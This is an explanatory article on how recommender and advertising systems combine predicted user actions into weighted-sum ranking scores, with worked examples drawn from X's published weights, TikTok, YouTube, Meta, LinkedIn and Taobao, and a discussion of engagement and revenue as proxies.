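# Weighted-sum rewards in recommender and ranking systems: engagement, revenue and the risk of over-optimising proxies

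## How a ranking system turns predictions into an order

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a collection too large to look through, and puts them in order. The items may be posts, videos, songs, films or goods. The feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X are recommender systems, as are Amazon's product suggestions and Netflix's rows of films. Search engines also rank items, but a person's search terms narrow the results, while a platform is almost free to choose what appears in a feed.

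The order matters because people stop scrolling before they have seen every post. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking posts, its users missed 70% of those in their feeds. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites this figure to explain why a large platform can hardly do without ranking, even when a feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows.

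Engineers used to write the ranking rules by hand. EdgeRank, Facebook's formula around 2010, set an item's priority from how close the user seemed to be to the poster, what type of item it was (photos counted for more than text) and how old it was. Machine-learned predictions of what the user will do have since replaced most such rules, but people usually still decide how much a predicted reply counts relative to a predicted like. They do this by giving each outcome a weight. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds the results to get the ranking score, which it uses to order items for one user at one moment.

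### Collecting candidates

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can trace most of what happens when a user opens the app. According to X (2026), the system fetches the user's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers candidates, meaning posts that might appear. It gets recent posts by followed accounts from an in-memory store. To find posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, a retrieval model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Antipov's (2026) Russian trade-press account of the code, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, says this step reduces millions of possible posts to a small selection. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the same release, puts the whole candidate pool at a few thousand posts.

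Collection is deliberately crude. Narayanan explains that it only has to choose posts, not order them, so it can run fast enough to cover everything. The slow, accurate model then runs on what is left. Meta's systems also narrow the pool in stages. *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) lists four stages between billions of available items and the finished page: retrieval, two rounds of ranking and a final re-ranking. In another Meta product, described in *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model keeps about 1,000 videos and the system calculates a relevance score for the top 200.

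Filters also remove posts before scoring. X drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing muted words. Changing the weights cannot bring back an item that retrieval missed or a filter removed.

### Predicting several behaviours

For each remaining candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X's May 2026 description lists fifteen. Most are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Four are signs of displeasure: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post.

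However complex the model, it makes its estimates by looking for patterns in how similar users behaved towards similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, generates interaction records on more than half a million videos. Even so, people are hard to predict. In 2023 he put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. A ranking system therefore mostly compares small probabilities, and its predictions are more accurate across a large audience than for any one person.

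Some predicted outcomes are amounts instead of probabilities. YouTube's system estimates how long the user will watch a video, counting zero minutes if the user doesn't click on it. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a leaked TikTok formula that combines both kinds, giving separate weights to the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and to the expected playing time.

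### Adding the predictions up

Written out for one user and one item with *k* predicted outcomes, the basic formula is:

ranking score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + … + (weightₖ × predictionₖ)

or, in short, score = Σ weight × predicted outcome. Unwelcome outcomes get negative weights. Practitioners sometimes call this sum a "value model", as the newsletter *Ranking models explained deep dive* does. The name promises a little too much, since the only values in it are the ones that the people who set the weights put there.

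This example, with invented numbers, shows how the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a system ranks two posts using only predicted likes and replies. A like has a weight of 1, and the table gives the posts' scores under two possible weights for a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a puppy | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 |
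| A complaint about cyclists | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 | 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 |

The complaint ranks first with a reply weight of 10, and the puppy post ranks first with a weight of 4. The two tie at a weight of 5. Only the weight changes between these cases, while the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

The weights in such a formula multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. X's published weights of 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report therefore don't mean that a single report cancels 468 likes, as people concluded. A score also doesn't translate directly into audience size. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan, in a Knight First Amendment Institute commentary on that code, warns against concluding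 that those posts reached two to four times as many people. The effect on reach depends on the user, the post and how people react once they see it, and only an experiment could measure it.

### Re-ordering and advertisements

If a feed were sorted by score alone, a prolific author whom the user often engages with would crowd out everything else, because each of that author's posts would score highly. X's model can't correct for this because it scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a later step has to add variety. X scores posts separately so that a post's score stays the same whatever else is in the batch, which lets the system store and reuse scores.

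In X's August 2026 code, that step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. (The figures fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where *n* is the number of the author's posts already counted.) In the example above, if a reply has a weight of 10 and the complaint's author already has a post higher up, the complaint's score falls from 0.45 to about 0.28, below the puppy post's 0.30. Posts from accounts the user does not follow also lose a quarter of their score. Another component then spreads out similar posts, and Antipov observes that X knowingly gives up some ranking score for this variety. According to Narayanan, a mixed feed also protects against wrong predictions about what the user wants just now.

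The system then selects the top 50 posts, runs final checks for spam, violence and deleted material, and shows about 35. The spare posts replace any that the checks remove.

Advertisements come last, after the organic items described so far, which appear without anyone having paid for their placement. X's code has a separate module for placing advertisements among the organic posts. By the same blogger's reading, this module can reorder those posts again so that an advertisement sits only beside posts the advertiser would accept. Facebook's main feed also combines the output of several systems. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* covers posts from friends, groups and followed pages, and notes that advertisements and suggested content come from other systems. The weighted sum for organic posts therefore explains only part of what a user sees.

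### Prediction, reward and measurement

The model's predictions, the outcomes the score rewards and the company's metrics can go wrong separately, but discussions of "the algorithm" tend to conflate them.

The model's predictions can be checked against what users actually do. If the model gives a thousand posts a 4% chance of a reply, about forty should get one. More data and better models make the predictions more accurate.

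The score can't be tested this way, because its weights express what somebody wants more of. No observation could show that a reply is worth ten likes. Milli and colleagues report that employees typically choose the weights, drawing on experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. They also change the weights often, which is why Twitter kept them in a separate file when it released its code in 2023. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the later releases, the X user Mick counts several changes since August 2026. A platform can have excellent predictions and still promote the wrong posts, because it can use an accurate forecast of who will reply in anger either to show the post or to hide it.

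Companies check whether a change is an improvement by running A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions of a system and compare the results. The measure they compare is often not part of the ranking score. A typical one is the share of users who open the app on a given day. The system cannot easily use this measure to rank a single post, because nobody can trace tomorrow's visit back to one post in today's feed. Likes and viewing time are available immediately for each post, which Narayanan considers the main reason platforms rank by engagement.

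Experiments also miss some effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so it would have chosen the worse policy based on a test of a few weeks. Few tests run for a year, and the company makes many other changes in that time. Even a very long test misses some effects. If a feed damages public debate, the damage also reaches people in the comparison group, so the difference between the groups stays near zero.

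### What the score stands in for

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they actually want. Engagement is a proxy for company profit, on the reasoning that engaged users come back and see more advertisements. In a shop, the proxy may be predicted sales or margin, where margin is what the shop keeps from a sale after direct costs. If a shop pays $28 for a lamp and its delivery and sells the lamp for $40, its margin is $12. Margin is close to what the shop's owners want but is a poor guide to what the buyer wants, since raising the lamp's price to $45 increases the margin and leaves the buyer worse off.

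Companies also treat engagement as a proxy for user welfare, meaning how well the items shown serve a person, judged by what they would endorse on reflection and by the effects on their life. Engagement is some evidence of welfare, since people mostly do not finish films that bore them. Some behaviours are better evidence than others. Milli and colleagues point out that a user may click on good and bad items alike but is more likely to reserve likes for the good ones.

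What people do, what they say they want and what is good for them can differ. Someone may watch furious arguments until one in the morning, ask for more local news in a survey, and benefit most from sleep. Narayanan argues that relying on passive signals such as viewing time widens the gap, because those signals record quick, automatic reactions. For example, a user may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger on an angry video that they later regret watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a gap between behaviour and stated preference on Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them.

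Asking people what they want is not a reliable guide either, because they can sincerely ask for something that does them no good. The same researchers found that ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content but may have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mainly see views they already share. Milli and colleagues define an item's true value as the value the user would place on it after reflection, and they acknowledge that true value is hard to define. No log records it, so any system that ranks millions of items a second has to rely on a proxy.

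A proxy tends to become a less reliable measure once people make it a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012. Thumbnails made to attract clicks, many of them sexualised, spread across the site, and the company switched to ranking by watch time.

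## The weights that social feeds put on engagement

Large platforms rarely publish the weights in their ranking scores. Twitter published its weights in 2023, and X did so again on 13 August 2026, when it added the settings of its live "For You" feed to its public code. The table gives the main weights as Antipov reports them. The last column divides each weight by that of a like, because only the ratios affect the order. Doubling every weight would double every score and leave the posts in the same order.

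| Predicted action | Weight | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 |
| Quote | 5 | 10 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 40 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report the post | −234 | −468 |

Other readings of the code give the same weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, repeats the positive ones from Business Insider, and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, matches the whole table. The agency also lists smaller weights, such as 0.4 for clicking on a post, 0.2 for opening a link and 0.05 for enlarging a photo. The system also predicts whether a user will visit the author's profile, but gives that prediction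 a weight of 0.

X still used a weighted sum after saying in January 2026 that it had removed hand-engineered features from the system, a statement reported in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Features are a model's inputs, while the weights apply to its outputs. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that the engineer-tuned sum was gone, then found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions. For later releases, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the number of predictions at about sixty in August, and Mick counts 31 scores in early December.

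### Why a report does not cancel 468 likes

The last row of the table led to the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply predictions, not counts. According to Antipov, X also explains in the note that the number is so large because a viewer is, on average, over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it.

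If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking an average post, the like term adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score. If a report is a thousand times less likely than a like, its probability is 0.00002, and the report term subtracts 234 × 0.00002 = 0.0047, less than half of what the like term adds. With a weight of −1, the report term would subtract 0.00002 and would almost never change the order of posts.

So a weight reflects both how much X wants an action and how rare the action is, and the published number doesn't separate the two. Copying a link may have a weight of 20 partly because few people do it. The negative weights are hard to interpret for the same reason. A block has only about half the weight of a mute, although blocking an author seems harsher. People may block more often than they mute, but X's note compares only the frequency of reports and likes.

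Past reports matter indirectly, because the model learns from them. According to code comments that Antipov found, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it. The system also counts a report only if the person making it saw the post in their home feed. A group that opens a post from a chat link and reports it together should therefore achieve little this way. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, since coordinated reports could still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

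### A worked example

Suppose the system compares two posts for the same viewer using five of the predictions. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and post B is an argument about school uniforms. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are those of August 2026.

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Adds to A | Chance for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.02 | 0.0100 |
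| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.02 | 0.1000 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.0047 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| **Ranking score** | | | **0.044** | | **0.063** |

Post B ranks first because the viewer is four times as likely to reply to it as to post A, even though the viewer is less likely to like it, twice as likely to mark it "not interested" and five times as likely to report it. If X halved the reply weight to 2.5, post A would rank first, with a score of 0.031 to post B's 0.013. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 3.7.

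Copying the link has the largest positive weight in the table but doesn't affect this comparison, because the viewer is equally likely to copy either link. An action affects the order only to the extent that its probability differs between posts. Readers therefore can't tell from a list of weights which actions matter most in practice, though much of the advice to authors after the release was based on the assumption that they could.

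A tiny weight can also change the ranking. X gives viewing time a weight of 0.004 per second, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calculates that 125 seconds of viewing count as much as a like that is certain to happen. But likes are never certain, and in the example they add only 0.01 or 0.025. If predicted viewing time enters the sum in plain seconds, an extra five seconds on post A would add 0.02, just enough to put it ahead of post B. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions, so this arithmetic is an illustration rather than a measurement.

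### Adjustments to the sum

After adding up the weighted terms, X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account and by 0.625 if the post is the author's second. If post B came from an account the viewer doesn't follow, its score would fall to 0.048, still above post A's. If it were also that account's second post, its score would fall to 0.030, below post A's. The 0.75 factor also applies to replies and reposts by accounts the viewer follows, but not to their original posts.

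Another rule changes a weight before the weighted terms are added. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight for their original posts from 5 to 20. If post A came from such an account, its score would rise from 0.044 to 0.119, almost twice that of post B. The increase depends on the predicted probability of a reply, so it does little for a friend whose posts the viewer never answers.

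The system compresses the scores of posts whose negative terms outweigh the positive ones into a narrow band just above zero. These posts keep their order among themselves but rank below all others. The August code can also lift one post to around 15th or 16th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, it has fewer than 1,000 recorded views and it is less than a day old. The model has little data on such posts, and showing them to people provides more.

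### Twitter's weights in 2023

Twitter's 2023 formula was also a weighted sum. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that a retweet counted twice as much as a like, and that a reply the tweet's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

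X weighted a reply as much as 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, while the penalty for a report fell from 738 likes to 468. The weights depend partly on how often people reply and on what the model predicts, and X replaced the model between those dates, so the lower reply weight doesn't establish that X now cares less about conversation. Between people who follow each other, a reply to an original post now counts as much as 40 likes, more than an ordinary reply did in 2023.

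In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Narayanan praises two features of the 2023 formula. The heavy weight on negative feedback let users improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. Twitter also appeared not to predict passive behaviour, such as pausing on a post while scrolling, which he distrusts as a signal. X has kept the heavy negative weights but now counts viewing time.

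### Changes since August

Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that by early December X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and cut that of a click to 0.274. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger, which suggests that somebody chose a round percentage.

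The penalty for "not interested" fell from the equivalent of 86 likes in August to 79 in December, because the like weight rose faster than the penalty. Mick's headline claim that the penalty has increased is true in absolute terms and also relative to a reply, assuming the basic reply weight is still 5. With the December weights for likes and "not interested" and the other weights unchanged, post A in the example would score 0.048 and post B 0.055, reducing post B's lead from 0.020 to 0.007.

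X has also begun to label posts that push people to reply, share or click, since authors write such posts to collect the actions the formula rewards. X says the system ignores predicted replies when it ranks a post with the reply label. The December release looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but one switch is missing from the public code, so Mick can't confirm that the rule is in force but thinks it probably is.

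X may be about to make a larger change to its recommendation system. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, had announced that the system would better predict how long a user will view a post and would identify posts that people read from beginning to end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained how it would introduce the new models or how much weight they would have relative to existing engagement signals.

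Ranking posts by viewing time gives different results from ranking them by completed reading. Suppose someone reads a two-line joke in four seconds, then gives up halfway through a long article after a minute. The article scores higher on viewing time, but only the joke counts as completed. A system that rewards both needs a weight for each, and those weights affect how much it favours longer posts. Mick's December reading contains little information about this balance. It reports a weight of 0.385 for opening a post and staying at least ten seconds, and a new prediction of whether someone will finish a video, which X has so far given a weight of 0.

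### What X still withholds

In August, X said it wanted people to be able to answer for themselves "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The January release had fallen well short of that. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that it lacked the weights, the training data and the final model.

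The August release supplied the weights and the code that trains the model. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company can run the ranker themselves. According to Antipov, they can run only smaller configurations with synthetic data. They don't have users' records, so they can't reproduce the probabilities that the weights would multiply for a real person. Some settings also differ between experimental groups. Outsiders can therefore explain how X would rank posts A and B given the invented numbers above, but not why a particular user saw a particular post.

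The missing probabilities matter for the dispute about political bias. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued in January that X no longer needs a rule favouring angry or populist posts, because its model learns from past behaviour that such posts attract replies and the system then promotes them. Publishing the weights doesn't rebut this, since any such slant would be in the probabilities. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that fits his account, in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest. But the weights also have an effect, because the same probabilities would promote fewer arguments if replies counted for less.

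### The TikTok and YouTube formulas

TikTok's formula became public through a leak. In December 2021 Ben Smith of the New York Times described an internal document, *TikTok Algo 101*, which explained the system to employees without technical training. It gave a simplified version:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playing time) × V(playing time) + P(play) × V(play)

P stands for a probability, E for an expected amount and V for a weight. The formula has the same structure as X's and as the interaction points Facebook introduced in 2018. Smith gave no values for V, so outsiders couldn't tell how many seconds of playing time counted as much as a comment. The simplified formula has no negative terms. It rewarded playing time directly almost five years before Musk's announcement about viewing time on X.

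YouTube's engineers had published a more detailed account two years earlier. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google, describes the ranker that chooses what to suggest to someone watching a video. The ranker predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. A single neural network makes all the predictions. It contains several smaller networks, called experts, and learns how much each prediction should draw on each expert. This design lets related predictions share parts of the network without forcing clicks and satisfaction to rely on the same patterns.

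The paper also corrects for the effect of position on clicks. People click on the top suggestion partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on those clicks would learn that whatever the old system placed first was good. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that learns the effect of position during training, and the system leaves that effect out when it ranks new videos.

### Multiplying predictions instead of adding them

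Unlike X and TikTok, YouTube's 2019 ranker combined its predictions by what Zhao and colleagues call weighted multiplication, with weights that engineers tuned by hand. The usual way to do this is to raise each prediction to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

score = prediction₁^weight₁ × prediction₂^weight₂ × … × predictionₖ^weightₖ

Taking logarithms turns this back into a weighted sum, log(score) = Σ weight × log(prediction). Doubling a prediction adds the same amount to this sum whatever its starting value, so going from a 1% to a 2% chance of a reply counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. In a weighted sum of the predictions themselves, the second step counts ten times as much as the first.

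The two methods can rank the same posts differently. Suppose a system considers only likes and replies. Post A from the earlier example has chances of 0.05 and 0.005. Post C, a photo of a sunset, has chances of 0.10 and 0.0002, because many people like sunset photos but hardly anyone replies to them. With X's August weights, the weighted sum puts post C narrowly ahead, at 0.051 to 0.050, because its likes make up for its lack of replies. If the system instead multiplies the two chances, giving each a power of 1, post A scores 0.00025 and post C only 0.00002. One very low prediction greatly reduces the product, so multiplying favours posts that do reasonably well on everything. It also gives a score of zero to any post with replies turned off, unless engineers make an exception.

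Multiplying the predicted chances of each action, instead of adding them, avoids the problem of rarity that makes X's weights hard to interpret. If every post's chance of a reply fell to a tenth, every product would shrink by the same factor and the order of posts wouldn't change. In a weighted sum, engineers would have to multiply the reply weight by ten to keep the same order.

Reports are more awkward to include. Multiplying by the chance of a report would reward the posts that people report, so a designer might multiply by the chance that the viewer does *not* report the post. For post B that chance is 0.9999, so multiplying by it leaves the score almost unchanged. Even raised to the power of 234, it lowers the score by only about 2%.

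Ranking systems also multiply predictions when one outcome can happen only after another. If a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking on a video and would then watch for 200 seconds on average, the expected watch time is 0.10 × 200 = 20 seconds. This step follows from the rules of probability, so designers don't have to choose a weight unless they then add the expected watch time to terms for likes and comments, as TikTok's formula does with playing time.

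## How revenue, margin and advertising enter the score

Advertising systems multiply the chance of a click by what the advertiser will pay, much as video rankers multiply that chance by viewing time. If an advertiser will pay up to $2 for a click, and a viewer has a 1% chance of clicking, showing the advertisement once is worth up to $0.02 to the platform. Shops can do the same with the price of a product, and booking sites with their commission. It is harder to compare these sums with likes and comments, which have no price.

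### Advertising auctions

Platforms hold an automatic auction whenever they have a place for an advertisement. The basic score multiplies the bid, which is the most the advertiser will pay for a click or some other action, by the predicted chance of that action:

score = bid × predicted action rate

Meta's *Bidding overview*, written for developers, calls the result an "effective bid" and calculates it from the amount of the bid, the advertiser's bidding strategy and the probability of the result the advertiser wants. Meta then adds something for the user. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, a trade report from March 2026, the company combines the bid and the likelihood of action with the quality and relevance of the advertisement. Power Digital, a marketing agency, writes this out as a formula:

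total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

Suppose a mattress shop bids $2 for a click and a bookshop bids $1. The viewer has a 1% chance of clicking the mattress shop's advertisement and a 1.5% chance of clicking the bookshop's. Without the quality term, the mattress shop wins by $0.020 to $0.015. If quality adds $0.002 to the mattress shop's score and $0.009 to the bookshop's, the bookshop wins by $0.024 to $0.022.

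Meta adds an advertisement's quality to a dollar amount, so quality has to be expressed in dollars even though it has no natural price. Whoever sets the conversion scale decides how much advertising income Meta will give up to show a better advertisement. Meta has not published that scale. Its quality scores are also predictions, based partly on user feedback, so the quality term is a proxy too.

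Google is less specific about its formula for search advertisements. *About Ad Rank* lists six factors: the bid, the quality of the advertisement and of the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, the competitiveness of the auction, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Google calculates Ad Rank once to decide whether an advertisement may appear and again to decide where. In its example, seven advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. The minimum is 0, so the last three don't appear. The area above the search results requires at least 40, so only the first two appear there. Google also says that advertisers with better advertisements often pay less per click.

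The Chinese shop JD.com has published more of its arithmetic. Carrion, Wang and colleagues, in *Blending Advertising with Organic Content in E-commerce via Virtual Bids*, describe two ways of ranking the advertisements that appear among the recommendations on its product pages. The older system raised the predicted click rate to a power *t*, which engineers tuned by experiment:

score = bid × (predicted click rate)^*t*

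With *t* = 1, this is the basic score. With *t* = 2, a 1% rise in the predicted click rate raises the score about as much as a 2% rise in the bid, so the system favours advertisements that are more likely to be clicked over those with higher bids.

The newer system adds a "virtual bid" to every advertiser's bid. It stands for what a click on an advertisement is worth to JD.com beyond the payment:

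score = (bid + virtual bid) × predicted click rate

Here is how the two advertisements fare under each rule.

| Rule | Mattress shop | Bookshop | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid × click rate | 0.020 | 0.015 | Mattress shop |
| The same, plus the invented quality terms | 0.022 | 0.024 | Bookshop |
| Bid × click rate squared | 0.000200 | 0.000225 | Bookshop |
| Virtual bid of $1.50 | 0.0350 | 0.0375 | Bookshop |

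The two shops tie when *t* is about 1.7 or the virtual bid is $1. An engineer who raises *t* from 1.5 to 2 because a test went well has in effect decided that the bookshop's extra clicks are worth more than the mattress shop's extra money, perhaps without ever thinking about the value of a click.

Bachrach, Ceppi and colleagues (2014) studied auctions that maximise a weighted sum of the interests of the platform, advertisers and users. They measured the platform's interest by revenue, the advertisers' by the value they obtain, and the users' by the number of clicks on advertisements, though clicks capture little of what users get. They found that a platform can maximise this sum by adding a minimum price per click to the generalised second-price auction, a common type in which each winner pays the lowest price that would have kept its place.

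### Mixing advertisements with organic posts

An ad auction only compares ads with each other. To decide whether a slot should go to an ad, a platform has to compare the best ad with an organic post that earns nothing directly.

LinkedIn scores organic posts in units of engagement, while its advertising auction produces scores in dollars. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the organic score as a weighted sum like X's. The model predicts whether a member will like, comment on or share a post, or stay on it longer than a set time that varies by post type.

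In 2020, LinkedIn's engineers published a method for combining revenue and engagement. The system ranks organic posts and advertisements separately, then merges the lists to maximise revenue while keeping engagement at or above a set minimum. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of revenue and engagement.

For each place *i* in the feed, let *r* be the expected revenue from the advertisement, *a* the number of interactions expected if the advertisement appears, and *o* the number expected if the organic post appears. Let *x* be 1 if the place goes to the advertisement and 0 if it goes to the post. The company wants to

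maximise Σ xᵢrᵢ

subject to Σ [xᵢaᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)oᵢ] ≥ C

where *C* is the lowest total engagement it will accept. The usual method for such problems, due to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the limit with a price λ (lambda) for each interaction above or below the floor:

maximise Σ xᵢrᵢ + λ × (Σ [xᵢaᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)oᵢ] − C)

The part λC is the same however the company fills the feed, so it can't affect the choice. What remains is a separate sum for each place. An advertisement contributes r + λa, and an organic post contributes λo. The rule is therefore to show the advertisement when

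r + λa > λo

The ad's score and the organic post's score are both weighted sums of revenue and engagement, with the organic post's revenue equal to zero. The weight on engagement, λ, is a shadow price, meaning the revenue the company gives up, at the best arrangement, to raise the required minimum engagement by one interaction.

Suppose an advertisement and an organic post compete for one place. The advertisement would bring in $0.03 and 0.02 interactions, and the post would bring in 0.10 interactions and no revenue. If λ is $0.25 per interaction, the advertisement scores $0.03 + $0.005 = $0.035 and the post scores $0.025, so the advertisement appears. If λ is $0.50, the scores are $0.040 and $0.050, so the post appears. The scores are equal when λ is $0.375, which is the advertisement's $0.03 of revenue divided by the 0.08 extra interactions the post would bring in.

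Nobody has to choose λ directly, because the floor determines it. Suppose this is one of three places that the company could sell.

| Place | Revenue from an advertisement | Interactions lost | Revenue per interaction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.04 | 0.05 | $0.80 |
| Second | $0.03 | 0.08 | $0.375 |
| Third | $0.01 | 0.10 | $0.10 |

If the floor allows a loss of 0.13 interactions, the company sells the first two places, as it would with any λ between $0.10 and $0.375. If the floor allows a loss of only 0.05, the company sells just the first place, as it would with any λ between $0.375 and $0.80. With millions of places, the gaps between neighbouring values shrink and the range for λ narrows to almost a single price. So a manager who says only that advertising mustn't reduce engagement by more than 1% has implicitly put a dollar value on a comment.

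*Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (Basu, Chatterjee and Saha, 2016) reverses the objective and the constraint, maximising clicks while keeping revenue above a floor. Apart from a small extra term that makes the problem easier to compute, an item's score is its click probability plus a multiplier times its expected revenue. A λ of $0.25 per interaction corresponds to a multiplier of 4 interactions per dollar. If clicks are the only interactions in the example above, the advertisement scores 0.02 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.14 and the post scores 0.10, so the advertisement still wins. Maximising revenue with an engagement floor and maximising engagement with a revenue floor produce the same feed if the two floors lead to the same exchange rate.

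Basu and colleagues include another floor, on how often the feed shows a certain type of item, such as news articles. In the score, this floor becomes a flat bonus for every item of that type. Such a bonus in a ranking formula may therefore have started as a promise to another department.

### Why fixed advertising places waste engagement

Many feeds used to put advertisements in the same positions for everyone. This also implies many inconsistent exchange rates between revenue and interactions. If a company always sold the second and third places in the table, it would earn $0.04 and lose 0.18 interactions. If it sold the first and second instead, it would earn $0.07 and lose only 0.13. With the fixed layout, the company turns down $0.80 per lost interaction for the first place and accepts $0.10 for the third.

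Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, got this kind of double gain when it let the positions vary. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds*, describe the method, which the company deployed. For each page the system maximises

advertising value + α × recommendation value

where α (alpha) is the weight between the two. Recommendation value in a shop means gross merchandise volume, the total price of everything customers buy. The system also keeps the overall share of advertisements at or below a target. To do this it charges each advertisement a second price, ρ (rho), for the space it takes up, and shows advertisements on a page only if their benefit per advertisement exceeds ρ.

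A controller adjusts ρ during the day:

new ρ = old ρ × [1 + γ × (actual share ÷ target share − 1)]

γ (gamma) sets how fast the controller reacts. With a γ of 0.5, a target share of 10% and an actual share of 11%, ρ rises by 5% and fewer advertisements qualify. People choose α and the target share, and the controller determines ρ.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with fixed advertisement positions by replaying about 10 million page requests. With a target share of 10% and α at 0.5, one version of the new method raised advertising revenue by 13.4% and sales by 2.8%. An adaptation of LinkedIn's rule, which also accounts for the spacing between advertisements, raised them by 6.6% and 2.2%. They attribute the smaller gains to the adaptation optimising each page separately, while the new method can move advertisements from pages where they bring little benefit to pages where they bring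 more.

The live A/B tests covered six parts of the app. On the homepage, advertising revenue rose by 9.2%, sales by 1.1% and clicks by 0.2%, although the average advertisement moved down from 33rd place to 120th. Advertising revenue and sales also rose in the other five parts. The team adjusted α for each part to make sure that the results were positive, so Taobao traded sales for advertising revenue at different rates on, for instance, the homepage and the shopping cart. These gains show that the old layout was wasteful, but revenue and sales can still conflict. The same researchers traced a curve along which, once the waste is gone, raising one lowers the other.

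*The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) reports a field experiment at another large online marketplace that compared shadow prices with intensively hand-tuned weights. The shadow prices came from linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a sum under limits. Over 19 days and 329.3 million visits, they raised revenue by 1.80%, purchases by 1.55% and the value of sales by 1.39% compared with the hand-tuned weights. The researchers attribute these gains to more relevant items.

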